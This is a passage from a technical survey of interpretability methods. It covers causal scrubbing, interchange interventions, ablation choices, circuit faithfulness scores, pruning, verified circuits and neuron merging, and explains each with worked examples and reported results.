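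1. Draw a reference input from the dataset and start at the network's output.
2. For each unit that feeds the current one and has a counterpart in the program, draw a new input on which the counterpart has the same value as on the reference input. Repeat the procedure from that unit, with the new input as its reference.
3. For the remaining units that feed the current one, take their activations from one randomly drawn input.
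4. On reaching the input layer, use the current reference input. Compute the activations forward to the output and record the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answer is.
5. Repeat with many reference inputs and average the losses.

The program has only one job here, which is to decide which inputs count as equivalent. Nobody intervenes on it or compares its output with the network's. The score is the share of performance that survives:

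(loss with shuffled labels − loss after scrubbing) / (loss with shuffled labels − original loss).

Redwood Research applied this to a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The first claim was that three attention heads, which move information between positions, supply the information for the answer. Two of them check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. A second claim specified how the first two heads get their results, and a third claim specified how the third head does. Adding the second claim to the first left 88% of the performance, adding the third instead left 84%, and adding both left 72%. With all three claims, a single run can combine activations from up to 51 inputs.

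A second experiment tested explanations of induction, in which a language model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B when A comes up again. The simple explanation of how a two-layer model does this recovered only 35% of the performance. A broader explanation, in which the relevant heads compare three consecutive tokens (word pieces) instead of one and information can take several other routes, recovered 86%.

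More specific claims permit more swaps, so a detailed explanation tends to score lower than a vague one. Scores are therefore hard to compare across explanations, since a detailed explanation that scores 72% may reflect more understanding than a vague one that scores 88%. The method also needs other inputs in the dataset that share the required values, and it can't distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data.

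Causal scrubbing can also accept a wrong explanation because it averages the loss over inputs. Suppose that scrubbing raises the loss on one input from 1 to 3 and lowers it on another from 3 to 1. The average is still 2, so the explanation appears perfect. Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on artificial computations whose correct explanation they knew. It accepted the correct hypotheses but also some wrong ones, mainly because changes in the loss cancelled out in this way. Comparing outputs input by input, as IIA does, avoids this problem.

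One of the method's creators later wrote that its main contribution was negative. The team's explanations looked poor by this measure, and the team stopped working on interpretability a few months later. The same researcher argued that very faithful explanations are infeasible for networks beyond toy size, and that "no such explanation has ever been produced". Another researcher replied that the method had worked well on tiny networks, and that explanations of modular addition in particular had held up.

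### Where the tests disagree

A third approach, locally consistent abstraction, checks one step of the computation at a time. For each variable in the program, the researcher takes the activations of the units that feed its counterpart in the network. The researcher then computes the variable's value in two ways, once by running the network's step and translating the result, and once by translating the activations and running the program's step. The two values should match. A learning procedure can find the translations for the intermediate variables, but the output must translate to itself. Otherwise, a translation that turned every output into the same value would make any program pass.

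Each of the three approaches accepts some explanation that another rejects:

| Proposed explanation | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network always answers True and its hidden units are constant, but the program computes Y1 and Y2 before it answers True | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Two variables each hold a copy of the complete input, and the output is computed from the first | Reject | Accept | Reject |
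| The network averages two identical circuits, but the program contains only one | Reject | Reject | Usually accept |

In the first row, the program contains steps that the network doesn't perform. Swaps can't expose these steps because the steps never affect the output, which is all the first two tests check. The program fails the local test because no translation can turn a constant activation into a variable that is sometimes True and sometimes False. So an IIA of 100% doesn't guarantee that the full program is a constructive abstraction when there are several intermediate variables, although matching on every pair of inputs does guarantee it when there is only one.

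The false explanation in the second row scores 100% because scrubbing only swaps inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If a variable holds the complete input, only an identical input is equivalent, so the swap changes nothing. An interchange intervention exposes the false claim by setting the first copy to a different input. For example, if the first copy is aligned with h1 and h2 in the small hierarchical equality network, the explanation predicts that a swap will produce the source's answer, but the network combines the source's Y1 with the base's Y2.

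In the third row, swapping one circuit moves the average only halfway to the predicted output. The explanation also fails under scrubbing, which treats the second circuit as irrelevant and fills it with values from a random input. It passes the local test because that test normally takes all its activations from one run, in which both circuits agree. Whether the explanation should pass depends on its purpose. One circuit is enough to predict the network's ordinary answers, but someone who wants to remove the behaviour has to know about both.

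Scrubbing is stricter than the other two methods in that it treats each route from input to output separately, so a unit that feeds two others can send them activations from two different inputs. Ordinary swaps never produce some of these combinations, and an explanation may fail only on those. However, scrubbing's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation, while a single swap or a pass of local checks takes time proportional to that size.

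The approaches also treat small errors differently. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, with 64-bit numbers, and the proposed program uses 32-bit numbers. The local error at each step is tiny, but over a long simulation the rounding differences grow until the final positions are unrelated, so both interchange interventions and scrubbing count the program as wrong.

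### Training a network to match a program

Swaps can also be used to change a network. Interchange intervention training uses the program's output after a swap as the target for the network's output after the same swap, and adjusts the weights with the usual training procedure. The weights below the swapped units receive two corrections, one through the base run and one through the source run.

For the AND network, Geiger and colleagues made a single correction on the failing swap described above. It raised the weight of x1 in h1 from 0.45 to 0.5012 and the weight of x2 in h2 from 0.5 to 0.5512, with small changes to the output formula. All 32 swaps then passed. The network's four ordinary answers were correct both before and after the correction, so checking only those answers would not have detected the failure.

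On the grids of digits, the training improved ordinary performance as well:

| Training | Accuracy, new combinations | IIA, training pictures | IIA, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
| Extra pictures made by exchanging quadrants | 90.9% | 98.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| The same, without swaps between positions | 0.1% | 99.5% | 16.9% |

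Pictures made by exchanging quadrants did almost as well, so most of the gain was available without intervening on the network's internals. The version in the last row swapped activations only between the same positions in two pictures, never from, say, the top right of one to the bottom left of another. It had the highest IIA on the training pictures but the lowest on the new combinations, so a nearly perfect IIA on one set of inputs does not guarantee a high IIA on another.

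A language task shows more clearly that a network can answer well even when its internal computation matches the program poorly. The researchers trained BERT to judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, using sentences with words such as "every", "some" and "not". The program has one intermediate variable, the relation between the two verb phrases. For example, "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eats some bread". When BERT was trained with extra examples made by exchanging verb phrases, its answers were nearly perfect but its IIA was very low. With interchange intervention training at the sixth layer or later, its accuracy and IIA both reached about 100%.

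The low score applies only to the location tested, the activations above the verb in the first sentence. It rules out BERT storing the relation there in the form the program requires, but BERT could still compute the relation elsewhere or spread it over several positions.

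## What is lost when internal units are discarded?

In theory, marginalization loses little, since it preserves every ordinary output and rules out only interventions on the deleted units. But it substitutes the deleted units' formulas into the remaining ones, which makes those longer, so deleting most of a network this way does not make it easier to read. Practical methods instead replace a unit's value with another, often a constant. This shrinks the network but removes any information about the input that the unit carried.

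### Replacing a unit with a constant

In most networks, a unit also adds a constant, its bias, to its weighted sum. The sums for a whole layer are u = W·a + b, where a lists the previous layer's activations, W holds the weights and b holds the biases. If unit j always has the value c, it contributes c·W_j, where W_j lists its outgoing weights. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, deletes such a unit by removing W_j from W and changing the bias to b′ = b + c·W_j. The smaller network computes exactly what the original computes with unit j held at c, so all of the loss comes from holding the unit at a constant.

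The network z = ½(y1 + y2 + y3), which computes the larger of two numbers, shows what can be lost. If the inputs are whole numbers from 1 to 10, y3 = x1 + x2 has an average of 11. Replacing y3 with this average adds 5.5 to the bias, so the network becomes z = ½(y1 + y2) + 5.5. This is correct only when the inputs add up to 11. For the inputs 5 and 3, it outputs 6.5 instead of 5.

Researchers call this kind of replacement *ablation* and choose the new value in several ways. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the unit's average over a set of inputs, and resampling ablation uses the unit's value on another input. The table shows the results of ablating y3 in each way. The last column gives the average over all 100 pairs of inputs and, for resampling, over all possible sources of the new value.

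| Replacement for y3 | Value of y3 | Output on 5 and 3 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Mean | 11 | 6.5 | 4.125 |
| Resampling, here from 10 and 9 | 19 | 10.5 | 8.25 |
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 34.375 |

The mean has the lowest squared error of any constant. Resampling doubles that error because the resampled value varies as much as the original. Zero has the largest error because y3 is at least 2 on every input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes more generally that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a unit.

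Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the harm from ablation into deletion, which is the loss of information about the input, and spoofing, which is the insertion of false information. Spoofing makes the network treat the input as a different one, or as unlike anything in its training data. To reduce spoofing, they replace the unit with the constant that gives the lowest loss. They prove that no replacement that ignores the input can do better, because any such replacement is either a constant or a random choice among constants, and the average loss over several constants cannot be lower than the loss from the best one. Any harm beyond that minimum must therefore come from spoofing. For y3, the best constant is the mean, with an error of 4.125. Spoofing adds another 4.125 under resampling and 30.25 under zero ablation.

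Li and Janson measured this in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, using indirect object identification. In this task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. For the median component, the loss from the best constant was 33.0% of that from the mean, 17.7% of that from resampling and 11.1% of that from zero. So most of the harm that the usual methods had measured came from the replacement value, not the missing information. There is no formula for the best constant in a network of this kind. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes a routine that starts from the mean and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps.

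Replacing a unit's value with the best constant and resampling it test different claims, so a low loss under the first does not make resampling the wrong test. If the loss is low with the best constant, the network can manage without the unit's information, given a suitable fixed value. If the loss is low under resampling, the unit's value hardly matters, which is what causal scrubbing assumes about units outside an explanation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation and acknowledges that it is the weaker test. In early results, even one of the conditions of causal scrubbing was much harder to satisfy. The paper argues that implausible activations should harm performance far more often than they help, so mean ablation is unlikely to make an explanation look better than it is. As a further check, the parts the paper had called relevant were ablated,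 and performance collapsed.

### How circuit scores move with the choice

A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that researchers claim produces some behaviour by itself. They test the claim by ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring how much of the behaviour survives. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) studies how much the result depends on the details of the ablation. Its main example is the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The circuit's score is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, as a percentage of the same difference in the full network.

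The circuit's discoverers reported a score of 87%. They used mean ablation on whole attention heads and kept each head in the circuit active only at certain positions in the sentence. Resampling instead of averaging lowered the score, as did ignoring positions, while ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised it. Specifying both connections and positions, which most closely matches what the discoverers claimed, gave a median score well over 100%. Other combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit assigned a higher probability to the wrong name than to the right one.

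Even the order of averaging changes the score. Suppose the full network's leads on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the leads first gives a score of 98%, but scoring each sentence first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. In the real data, a few sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the network fairly well on average but not on many individual sentences.

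Resampling and mean ablation also have different baselines. In another task that Miller and colleagues examined, a model names a famous athlete's sport from three possible answers. Mean ablation of the whole model gives a score of about 33%, the same as guessing. Resampling the whole model from sentences about athletes in other sports gives 0%, because the substituted activations encode a wrong answer.

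The choice of ablation can even change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues tested this on a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program, so they knew its mechanism. At each position in a string, the program outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection in the network carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every string. Resampling therefore leaves this information intact, and the circuit can omit the connection. The circuit for zero ablation must include it, because zeroing the connection destroys the position information. Three automatic search methods had scored imperfectly in an earlier comparison because they were run with resampling but judged against the circuit for zero ablation. All three were perfect when judged against the circuit for resampling.

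The same choice arises in the language task. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves whatever information those sentences share, including that a name should come next. Testing whether a circuit also accounts for that information requires a method that removes it, such as zero ablation.

More recent work finds the same sensitivity in larger models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits from five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting D when "A B C D" is followed later by "A B C". They used resampling to choose which connections to keep, and the circuits of the four larger models averaged 88% to 96% accuracy under resampling. Accuracy was between 14% and 68% across the five models under mean ablation, and fell to near chance in the three largest under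 zero ablation.

Makou and colleagues also found that a common shortcut inflates scores. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any unit in the circuit, including connections that the search had rejected. For the connections that all conditions had in common, this raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest. (The searches also returned different circuits on repeated runs, so a good score doesn't make a circuit the only one.)

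### Estimating the cost of a replacement

Trying many constants for every unit would take too many runs, so Asiaee estimates the cost from the shape of the loss. Let a_s be a unit's activation on input s. Let g_s be the slope of the loss with respect to that activation, and h_s its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Replacing the activation with c on all n inputs changes the average loss by about

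ΔL(c) ≈ (1/n) · Σ_s [g_s·(c − a_s) + ½·h_s·(c − a_s)²].

This is a second-order Taylor expansion, which treats the loss near each activation as a parabola. If the total curvature is positive, the parabola has a lowest point, and the best constant is

c* = (Σ_s h_s·a_s − Σ_s g_s) / Σ_s h_s.

The first term is an average that gives more weight to inputs where the loss is more sensitive. For example, suppose a unit has activations 0 and 4 on two inputs, and the loss has zero slope on both and curvatures of 1 and 3. The best constant is (0 + 12)/4 = 3, while the plain mean is 2. The estimated loss increase is 3 with the best constant and 4 with the mean.

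If every slope is zero and every curvature has the same value α, the best constant is the unit's mean activation and the formula reduces to (α/2)·Var(a), where Var(a) is the variance of that activation. Variance-based pruning, an existing method, ranks units by this value and discards those whose activations vary least. The assumption about slopes is strong because it must hold on every input, not only on average.

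Another version measures harm by the squared change in the logits instead of the loss. If the logits are weighted sums of the layer's activations, replacing a_s with c changes them by (c − a_s)·W_j. The best constant is again the mean, and the average squared change is

Var(a)·‖W_j‖²,

where ‖W_j‖² is the sum of the squares of the unit's outgoing weights. For y3, the variance is 16.5 and the squared weight is ¼, which gives 4.125, the error for mean ablation in the table above. This score is exact in the last hidden layer. In earlier layers, it measures the change in the next layer's sums and uses that as a stand-in for the logits.

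The general estimate is less reliable further from the output. Its error depends on how quickly the curvature changes, and Asiaee's bound on that rate grows with the cube of the weights in all later layers. The bound also doesn't cover replacements that switch a later ReLU on or off.

### The same network at a different scale

Variance-based pruning does not account for how strongly a unit's outgoing weights affect the next layer. For example, it would remove unit B, with a variance of 0.25 and a squared outgoing weight norm of 1, before unit A, with a variance of 4 and a squared norm of 0.01.

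| Unit | Variance | Squared weight norm | Logit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| A, with activations scaled by 0.1 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |

Ranking by variance would discard B, while ranking by the logit score would discard A. Discarding B changes the logits about six times as much as discarding A.

The last row rescales A without changing the network's outputs. Multiplying A's incoming weights and bias by 0.1 multiplies its activation by 0.1, because ReLU(0.1·u) = 0.1·ReLU(u). Multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 then restores its effect on the next layer. A's variance falls to 0.04, so the variance ranking now discards A instead of B. A's logit score stays at 0.04 because the two changes cancel.

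Asiaee tested this on a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Asiaee multiplied the activations of the last hidden layer by random factors between 0.01 and 100 and divided the outgoing weights by the same factors. Each method selected 128 of the 256 units to keep, once before this rescaling and once after. Overlap was measured as the number of units in both selections divided by the number in either. Two random selections would share about 64 units out of 192, an overlap of about 0.33. The overlap was 1.000 for the logit score and 0.346 for variance. After the rescaling, the units selected by the logit score also had an IIA 0.131 higher than those selected by variance.

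The perfect overlap follows from the algebra, so the experiment mainly measures how badly variance can fail. The scaling factors are far more extreme than those expected in practice. Still, a fact about how a network computes should not depend on the units of measurement, and a ranking that changes under rescaling partly describes those units.

### What the reduced networks preserve under swaps

On the unmodified trained networks, variance and the logit score perform almost equally well. To measure IIA, Asiaee treated the reduced network as the program and matched each retained unit to the same unit in the original network. Each test used 2,000 swaps, in which every retained unit had a 50% chance of taking its value from the source. A swap counted as a match if the original and reduced networks then chose the same class. The table gives the results for the CIFAR-10 classifier and for ResNet-56,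 a deeper network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

| Network and method | 75% of units kept | 50% kept | 25% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, logit score | 0.858 | 0.675 | 0.483 |
| CIFAR-10, variance | 0.850 | 0.666 | 0.456 |
| CIFAR-10, loss curvature | 0.720 | 0.582 | 0.455 |
| CIFAR-10, random choice | 0.723 | 0.538 | 0.378 |
| CIFAR-100, logit score | 0.628 | 0.369 | 0.159 |
| CIFAR-100, variance | 0.620 | 0.361 | 0.152 |
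| CIFAR-100, loss curvature | 0.538 | 0.303 | 0.128 |

The logit score's lead over variance is small, and on CIFAR-10 it is not statistically significant with 75% or 50% of the units kept. Choosing units at random gives 0.723 with 75% kept, so much of the 0.858 is not due to careful selection. With 50% kept, even the best method differs from the original network on about a third of the swaps.

Accuracy on ordinary images can stay high despite this loss. In a network for handwritten digits with 512 units in its last hidden layer, keeping 384 units gave an accuracy of 98.1% and an IIA of 0.952. Keeping 256 gave an accuracy of 98.0%, but the IIA fell to 0.782. The remaining units were enough to pick the right digit on ordinary images, but the discarded units affected the output much more often after swaps, which combine activations from different images.

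The curvature method models the loss in the most detail but does no better than chance on CIFAR-10 with 75% of the units kept. One reason is that it scores each unit separately and adds up the scores, which is valid only if the units do not interact. In the network for the larger number, y1 and y2 each have a logit score of 1.38, so the predicted effect of discarding both is 2.76. The actual effect is 1.40, hardly more than that of discarding one, because errors in the two partly cancel. In the CIFAR-10 classifier, interactions between units made up about 72% of the squared size of the curvature matrix. Discarding a quarter of the original units, recomputing the scores and then discarding another quarter raised the curvature method's IIA from 0.584 to 0.614.

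Interactions can also make a unit look useless when it is a backup. If either of two units can do a job, removing one changes little, but removing both does much more damage. GPT-2 small has such backup heads for indirect object identification. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) scores methods for finding them by the probability that a method ranks a backup head above a head that isn't one, where 0.5 is chance. Ablating one head at a time scored 0.603 with zero ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation. Ranking heads by their effect when other heads are also ablated scored at least 0.941 with every kind of ablation tested. Choosing a better replacement value therefore helps a little, but not as much as ablating heads together.

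### Accuracy after retraining

People who prune a network to reduce the computation it needs usually fine-tune it afterwards, meaning they train it further. Asiaee tried this with DeiT-Tiny, a small transformer for images, on 100 classes of photographs. Each method discarded units from one layer of the last block, and the network was then fine-tuned for ten passes. The original accuracy was 84.62%.

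| Method | Before fine-tuning | After, 75% kept | After, 50% kept | After, 25% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit score | 83.2–84.6% | 85.16% | 84.78% | 84.88% |
| Variance | 83.2–84.6% | 84.50% | 85.00% | 84.70% |
| Random choice | 83.2–84.6% | 84.68% | 84.82% | 85.30% |
| Loss curvature | 71.6–76.1% | 84.66% | 84.66% | 84.96% |
| Weighted sums of retained units | 2.6–4.4% | 84.70% | 85.04% | 85.16% |

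The three methods in the first rows share one reported range before fine-tuning. The best result in the table comes from discarding three quarters of the units at random. Random pruning had kept at least 83.2% before fine-tuning, so it had little to recover, although Asiaee writes that fine-tuning "also rescues random pruning". The large recovery was in the last row, where a weighted sum of retained units replaced each discarded one, and the networks went from near chance to 85%.

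Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, but the recovery is much too large to be noise. It matters because an explanation is a claim about the weights that training produced, and fine-tuning changes those weights. High accuracy after fine-tuning shows that a network of the reduced size can learn the task, but not that the discarded units were idle in the original or that the original worked as the reduced network does. A researcher should therefore compare the reduced network with the original before any retraining. After retraining, the swaps have to be run again, and the retrained network has to match the original for the results to count as evidence about the original.

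### From logit error to a minimum IIA

The logit score estimates how far a network's outputs move, while IIA measures how often the chosen class stays the same. Asiaee proves a bound that connects them. After a swap, the margin is the gap between the original network's two highest logits. If every logit in the reduced network is within ε of its counterpart, the top logit falls by at most ε and any other logit rises by at most ε, so the gap shrinks by at most 2ε. The two networks therefore choose the same class if the margin is greater than 2ε.

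Now suppose that every margin is at least g. The networks can disagree only if some logit moves by at least g/2, which makes the squared distance between the two sets of logits at least g²/4. Let D be the average squared distance over all swaps. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and has an average of D can reach g²/4 on at most a fraction D/(g²/4) of swaps. Therefore

IIA ≥ 1 − 4D/g².

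With g = 2 and D = 0.05, the IIA is at least 1 − 0.2/4 = 0.95. A tighter bound is possible. Erasing the top logit's lead of g over another logit requires a squared distance of at least g²/2, reached when each moves g/2 toward the other. This gives IIA ≥ 1 − 2D/g², or at least 0.975 in the example.

Asiaee's bound is empty once D reaches g²/4, because it then only guarantees an IIA of at least zero. With g = 2, this happens at D = 1. It is also empty if even one swap leaves the original network with a tie, since g is then zero. A more general version allows for some small margins by subtracting their share:

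IIA ≥ 1 − (share of swaps with a margin of at most 2ε) − D/ε².

If 10% of swaps leave a margin of 2 or less, then ε = 1 and D = 0.05 give an IIA of at least 0.85.

D is a sum over all the logits. In a network with 100 classes, an average squared error of 0.05 per logit gives D = 5, so a margin of 2 gives no guarantee. D also has to describe the logits after swaps. The sum of the units' scores can be a poor estimate of D because units interact and because swaps produce combinations of activations that ordinary inputs do not.

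### Circuits with a proof

A bound on the average still permits failures on particular inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for circuits that provably match the network on every input in a region. They fix all units outside the circuit at constants, and require that

‖C(x) − L(x)‖ ≤ δ

for every input x within a chosen distance of one of a set of examples. Here C(x) is the circuit's output, L(x) is the network's output and δ is the tolerated difference.

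Since sampling can't rule out every failure, Hadad and colleagues use a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed limits on a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. Verifiers normally handle one network at a time, so they join the network and a copy of the circuit into a single network with a shared input. The verifier then checks whether the outputs of the two can differ by more than δ anywhere in the region.

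They compared this with a search that checks only sampled inputs. Both searches try removing one component at a time and leave it out if the circuit still passes the search's check. The components were single units for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and filters for the other datasets. A filter is a group of units that detect the same pattern across an image. The third column gives the share of circuits from the sampling search that stayed within the tolerance over the entire region. All the proved circuits did so by construction.

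| Dataset | Size, sampled | Held over the region, sampled | Size, proved | Time, sampled | Time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 0.3 s | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 0.2 s | 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 0.1 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

Most of the sampled circuits failed on some inputs close to the images they had matched. Keeping one to three more components usually fixed this, so the main drawback was computing time, which rose by a factor of about 2,000 or more.

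A second guarantee addresses the choice of ablation value. The circuit must stay within the tolerance when the units outside it are set to any activations they reach on inputs in the region. Depending on the dataset, only 38% to 58% of circuits found with zero ablation and 33% to 63% of those found with mean ablation met this condition. Proved circuits of similar size again met it every time.

Both guarantees cover only small regions around the chosen images. They concern the circuit's outputs and don't establish what any unit in the circuit represents. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

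Another kind of proof covers changes to the examples used to find a circuit. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) repeat the search many times, deleting examples at random each time, and count how often each component appears. They include components that appear in more than a share τ of the runs, exclude those absent from more than τ, and leave the rest undecided. If each example has a probability p of deletion, the decisions provably stay the same after any r changes to the examples, where r is log(1.5 − τ)/log(p), rounded down. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.9, r is 4. The guarantee is statistical because it relies on a limited number of runs. In GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones, with equal or better accuracy. Stability is weaker than faithfulness, though, since a search with a consistent bias would return the same wrong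 circuit every time.

### Why greedy removal can miss the smallest circuit

Removing components one at a time is a greedy method, and it can stop too early even when every check is a proof. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x1 and x2, that are each 0 or 1. The network combines six components with XOR, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1:

- v1 = x2
- v2 = x1 and v3 = x1
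- v4 = x1 XOR x2 and v5 = x1 XOR x2
- v6 = x2 XOR x2, which is always 0

Components v2 and v3 cancel each other out, as do v4 and v5, so the network's output is x2. Component v1 is a complete circuit by itself. But a greedy search that starts with all six components can remove only v6, because removing just one member of a pair leaves the other uncancelled, and removing v1 loses the answer. The search stops with five components, although one is enough.

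Adding a component can break a working circuit, as adding v2 to v1 does here. If additions never do this, a greedy search ends with a circuit that stops working when any component or group of components is removed. Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit meeting both of their guarantees still meets them after any addition, under two conditions. The region for the ablation values must contain the region for the inputs, and any mixture of activations that units reach on different inputs must also count as reachable.

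Even then, a smaller circuit may exist elsewhere in the network. Suppose that component A is enough for a task, and that B and C together are also enough. A greedy search that tries removing A first will discard it, because B and C still work, and will then have to keep both B and C.

To find the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues search for blocking sets, groups of components whose removal leaves no working circuit. In this example, the smallest blocking sets are {A, B} and {A, C}. Every working circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set, and A alone is the smallest selection that does so. If the search has found only some of the blocking sets, the same calculation gives a lower bound on the size of any working circuit. In their experiments, they searched for blocking sets of up to three components. Some of the greedy circuits matched the lower bound, which proves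 that no smaller circuit would have passed.

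## What is lost when units are merged, and how are variables spread over many units found?

Replacing a unit with a constant removes the information the unit carried about the input. If other units carry the same information, a researcher can preserve it by estimating the unit's activation from theirs. Engineers who shrink networks call this neuron merging.

### Replacing a unit with a weighted sum

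Suppose the next layer computes u = 3·a1 + 2·a2. On four inputs, a1 takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a2 takes the values 1, 3, 5 and 7. Then a2 always equals 2·a1 + 1, and substituting this formula gives

u = 3·a1 + 2·(2·a1 + 1) = 7·a1 + 2.

Merging removes the unit a2 and moves its outgoing weight to a1 and the bias, leaving u unchanged on all four inputs. Holding a2 at its mean of 4 would instead give u = 3·a1 + 8, which is off by up to 6.

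Real units are seldom exact copies, so the coefficients β used to merge them have to be fitted. Asiaee replaces a discarded activation a_j with β0 + Σ_k β_k·a_k, where the sum runs over retained units. The method then adds β_k·W_j to the outgoing weights of each retained unit k, and β0·W_j to the bias. It chooses the β values by least squares, with more weight on inputs where the loss is more sensitive, as in the estimate for constants. An optional penalty discourages large β values.

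A weighted sum with every β_k set to zero is a constant, so without the penalty a weighted sum always fits the calibration images (the ones used to choose the weights) at least as well as a constant does. Yet it did much worse than a constant under swaps. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, merging gave an IIA of 0.388, 0.282 and 0.217 with 75%, 50% and 25% of the units kept, while discarding units at random gave 0.723, 0.538 and 0.378. Merging was also the method that left the image transformer DeiT-Tiny near chance before fine-tuning.

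Asiaee suggests that the reason is overfitting. A weighted sum has more adjustable numbers than a constant, so it can fit quirks of the calibration images that new images don't share. Some of the results support this. Estimating each discarded unit from more retained units could make the outputs worse unless the penalty was strong enough. On handwritten digits, with 64 of 512 units kept, merging beat constants by about 0.05 in IIA, but its output probabilities were further from the original network's. A stronger penalty reduced that disadvantage by about a third. Overfitting could also explain the collapse of DeiT-Tiny, which failed on ordinary new images after the weighted sums were fitted to 1,024 images.

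Overfitting is a weaker explanation for CIFAR-10. With half the units kept, the merged classifier was still right on 86% to 87% of test images, while its IIA was only 0.282, and overfitting should have harmed performance on new images too. The swaps themselves are a likelier cause of the low IIA, as the two-unit example shows. The table gives the mean squared error in u over all pairs of base and source.

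| Replacement for a2 | No swap | Only a1 swapped | a1 and a2 swapped together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 2·a1 + 1 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Mean, 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If a researcher swaps only a1, the original network combines the source's a1 with the base's a2. The merged network has no separate a2, so it computes both contributions from the source. Its error is twice that of the constant, even though the merge is perfect on ordinary runs. Asiaee's test produces this mismatch all the time because it swaps retained units while the discarded ones keep their base values.

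Large weights of opposite sign make the problem worse. Suppose two retained units always have equal activations, and the fit estimates a third unit as 10 times the first minus 9 times the second. If both are 1, the estimate is 1. If a swap raises only the first to 2, the estimate is 11. Overfitting tends to produce such weights, so both explanations may be partly right.

The last column of the table fits the theory of variable merge, in which merging removes only the ability to intervene separately on members of a group. A researcher who always swaps a1 and a2 together finds no errors in the merged network. But swapping one group without disturbing another requires groups that don't overlap, and the layer can't be split that way when many discarded units are weighted sums of the same retained units.

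### Variables that lie between units

Concepts often share units in trained networks because each unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of activations. It can use a combination of units as easily as a single one, so training does little to push each concept into its own unit. A concept may correspond to a direction, a fixed pattern of activity across many units, and one unit may contribute to several such patterns. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky described such representations in 1986.

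Geiger and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a network for logical AND. Its inputs x1 and x2 are 0 or 1, and its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

- y1 = 0.94·x1 + 0.34·x2
- y2 = −0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°. The network outputs 1 if 1.28·y1 + 0.60·y2 equals 2, and 0 otherwise. That sum equals x1 + x2 up to rounding, so the network is right on all four inputs.

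The program is the same as for the earlier AND network, with V1 for x1 and V2 for x2. Aligning V1 with y1 and V2 with y2 fails, because each unit mixes the two inputs. Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees separates them:

- z1 = 0.94·y1 − 0.34·y2 = x1
- z2 = 0.34·y1 + 0.94·y2 = x2

The table shows a swap of V1 with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. The program predicts an output of 1 after the swap.

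| Run | y1, y2 | z1, z2 | 1.28·y1 + 0.60·y2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.34, 0.94 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Source | 1.28, 0.60 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Base with y1 from source | 1.28, 0.94 | 0.88, 1.32 | 2.20 | 0 |
| Base with z1 from source | 1.28, 0.60 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |

Swapping y1 produces a state that no input produces, and the network gives the wrong answer. Swapping z1 changes the record of x1 without changing that of x2. Over all 32 swaps of one variable, the alignment with y1 and y2 has an IIA of 81.25%, not far above the 75% that units with no effect would score on this task. The alignment with z1 and z2, which describes the same network's hidden layer in different variables, scores 100%.

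Merging y1 and y2 into one variable would not have helped. It would have lost no information, because the pair distinguishes all four inputs, but the merged variable would store the whole input and all the computation would happen in the last step.

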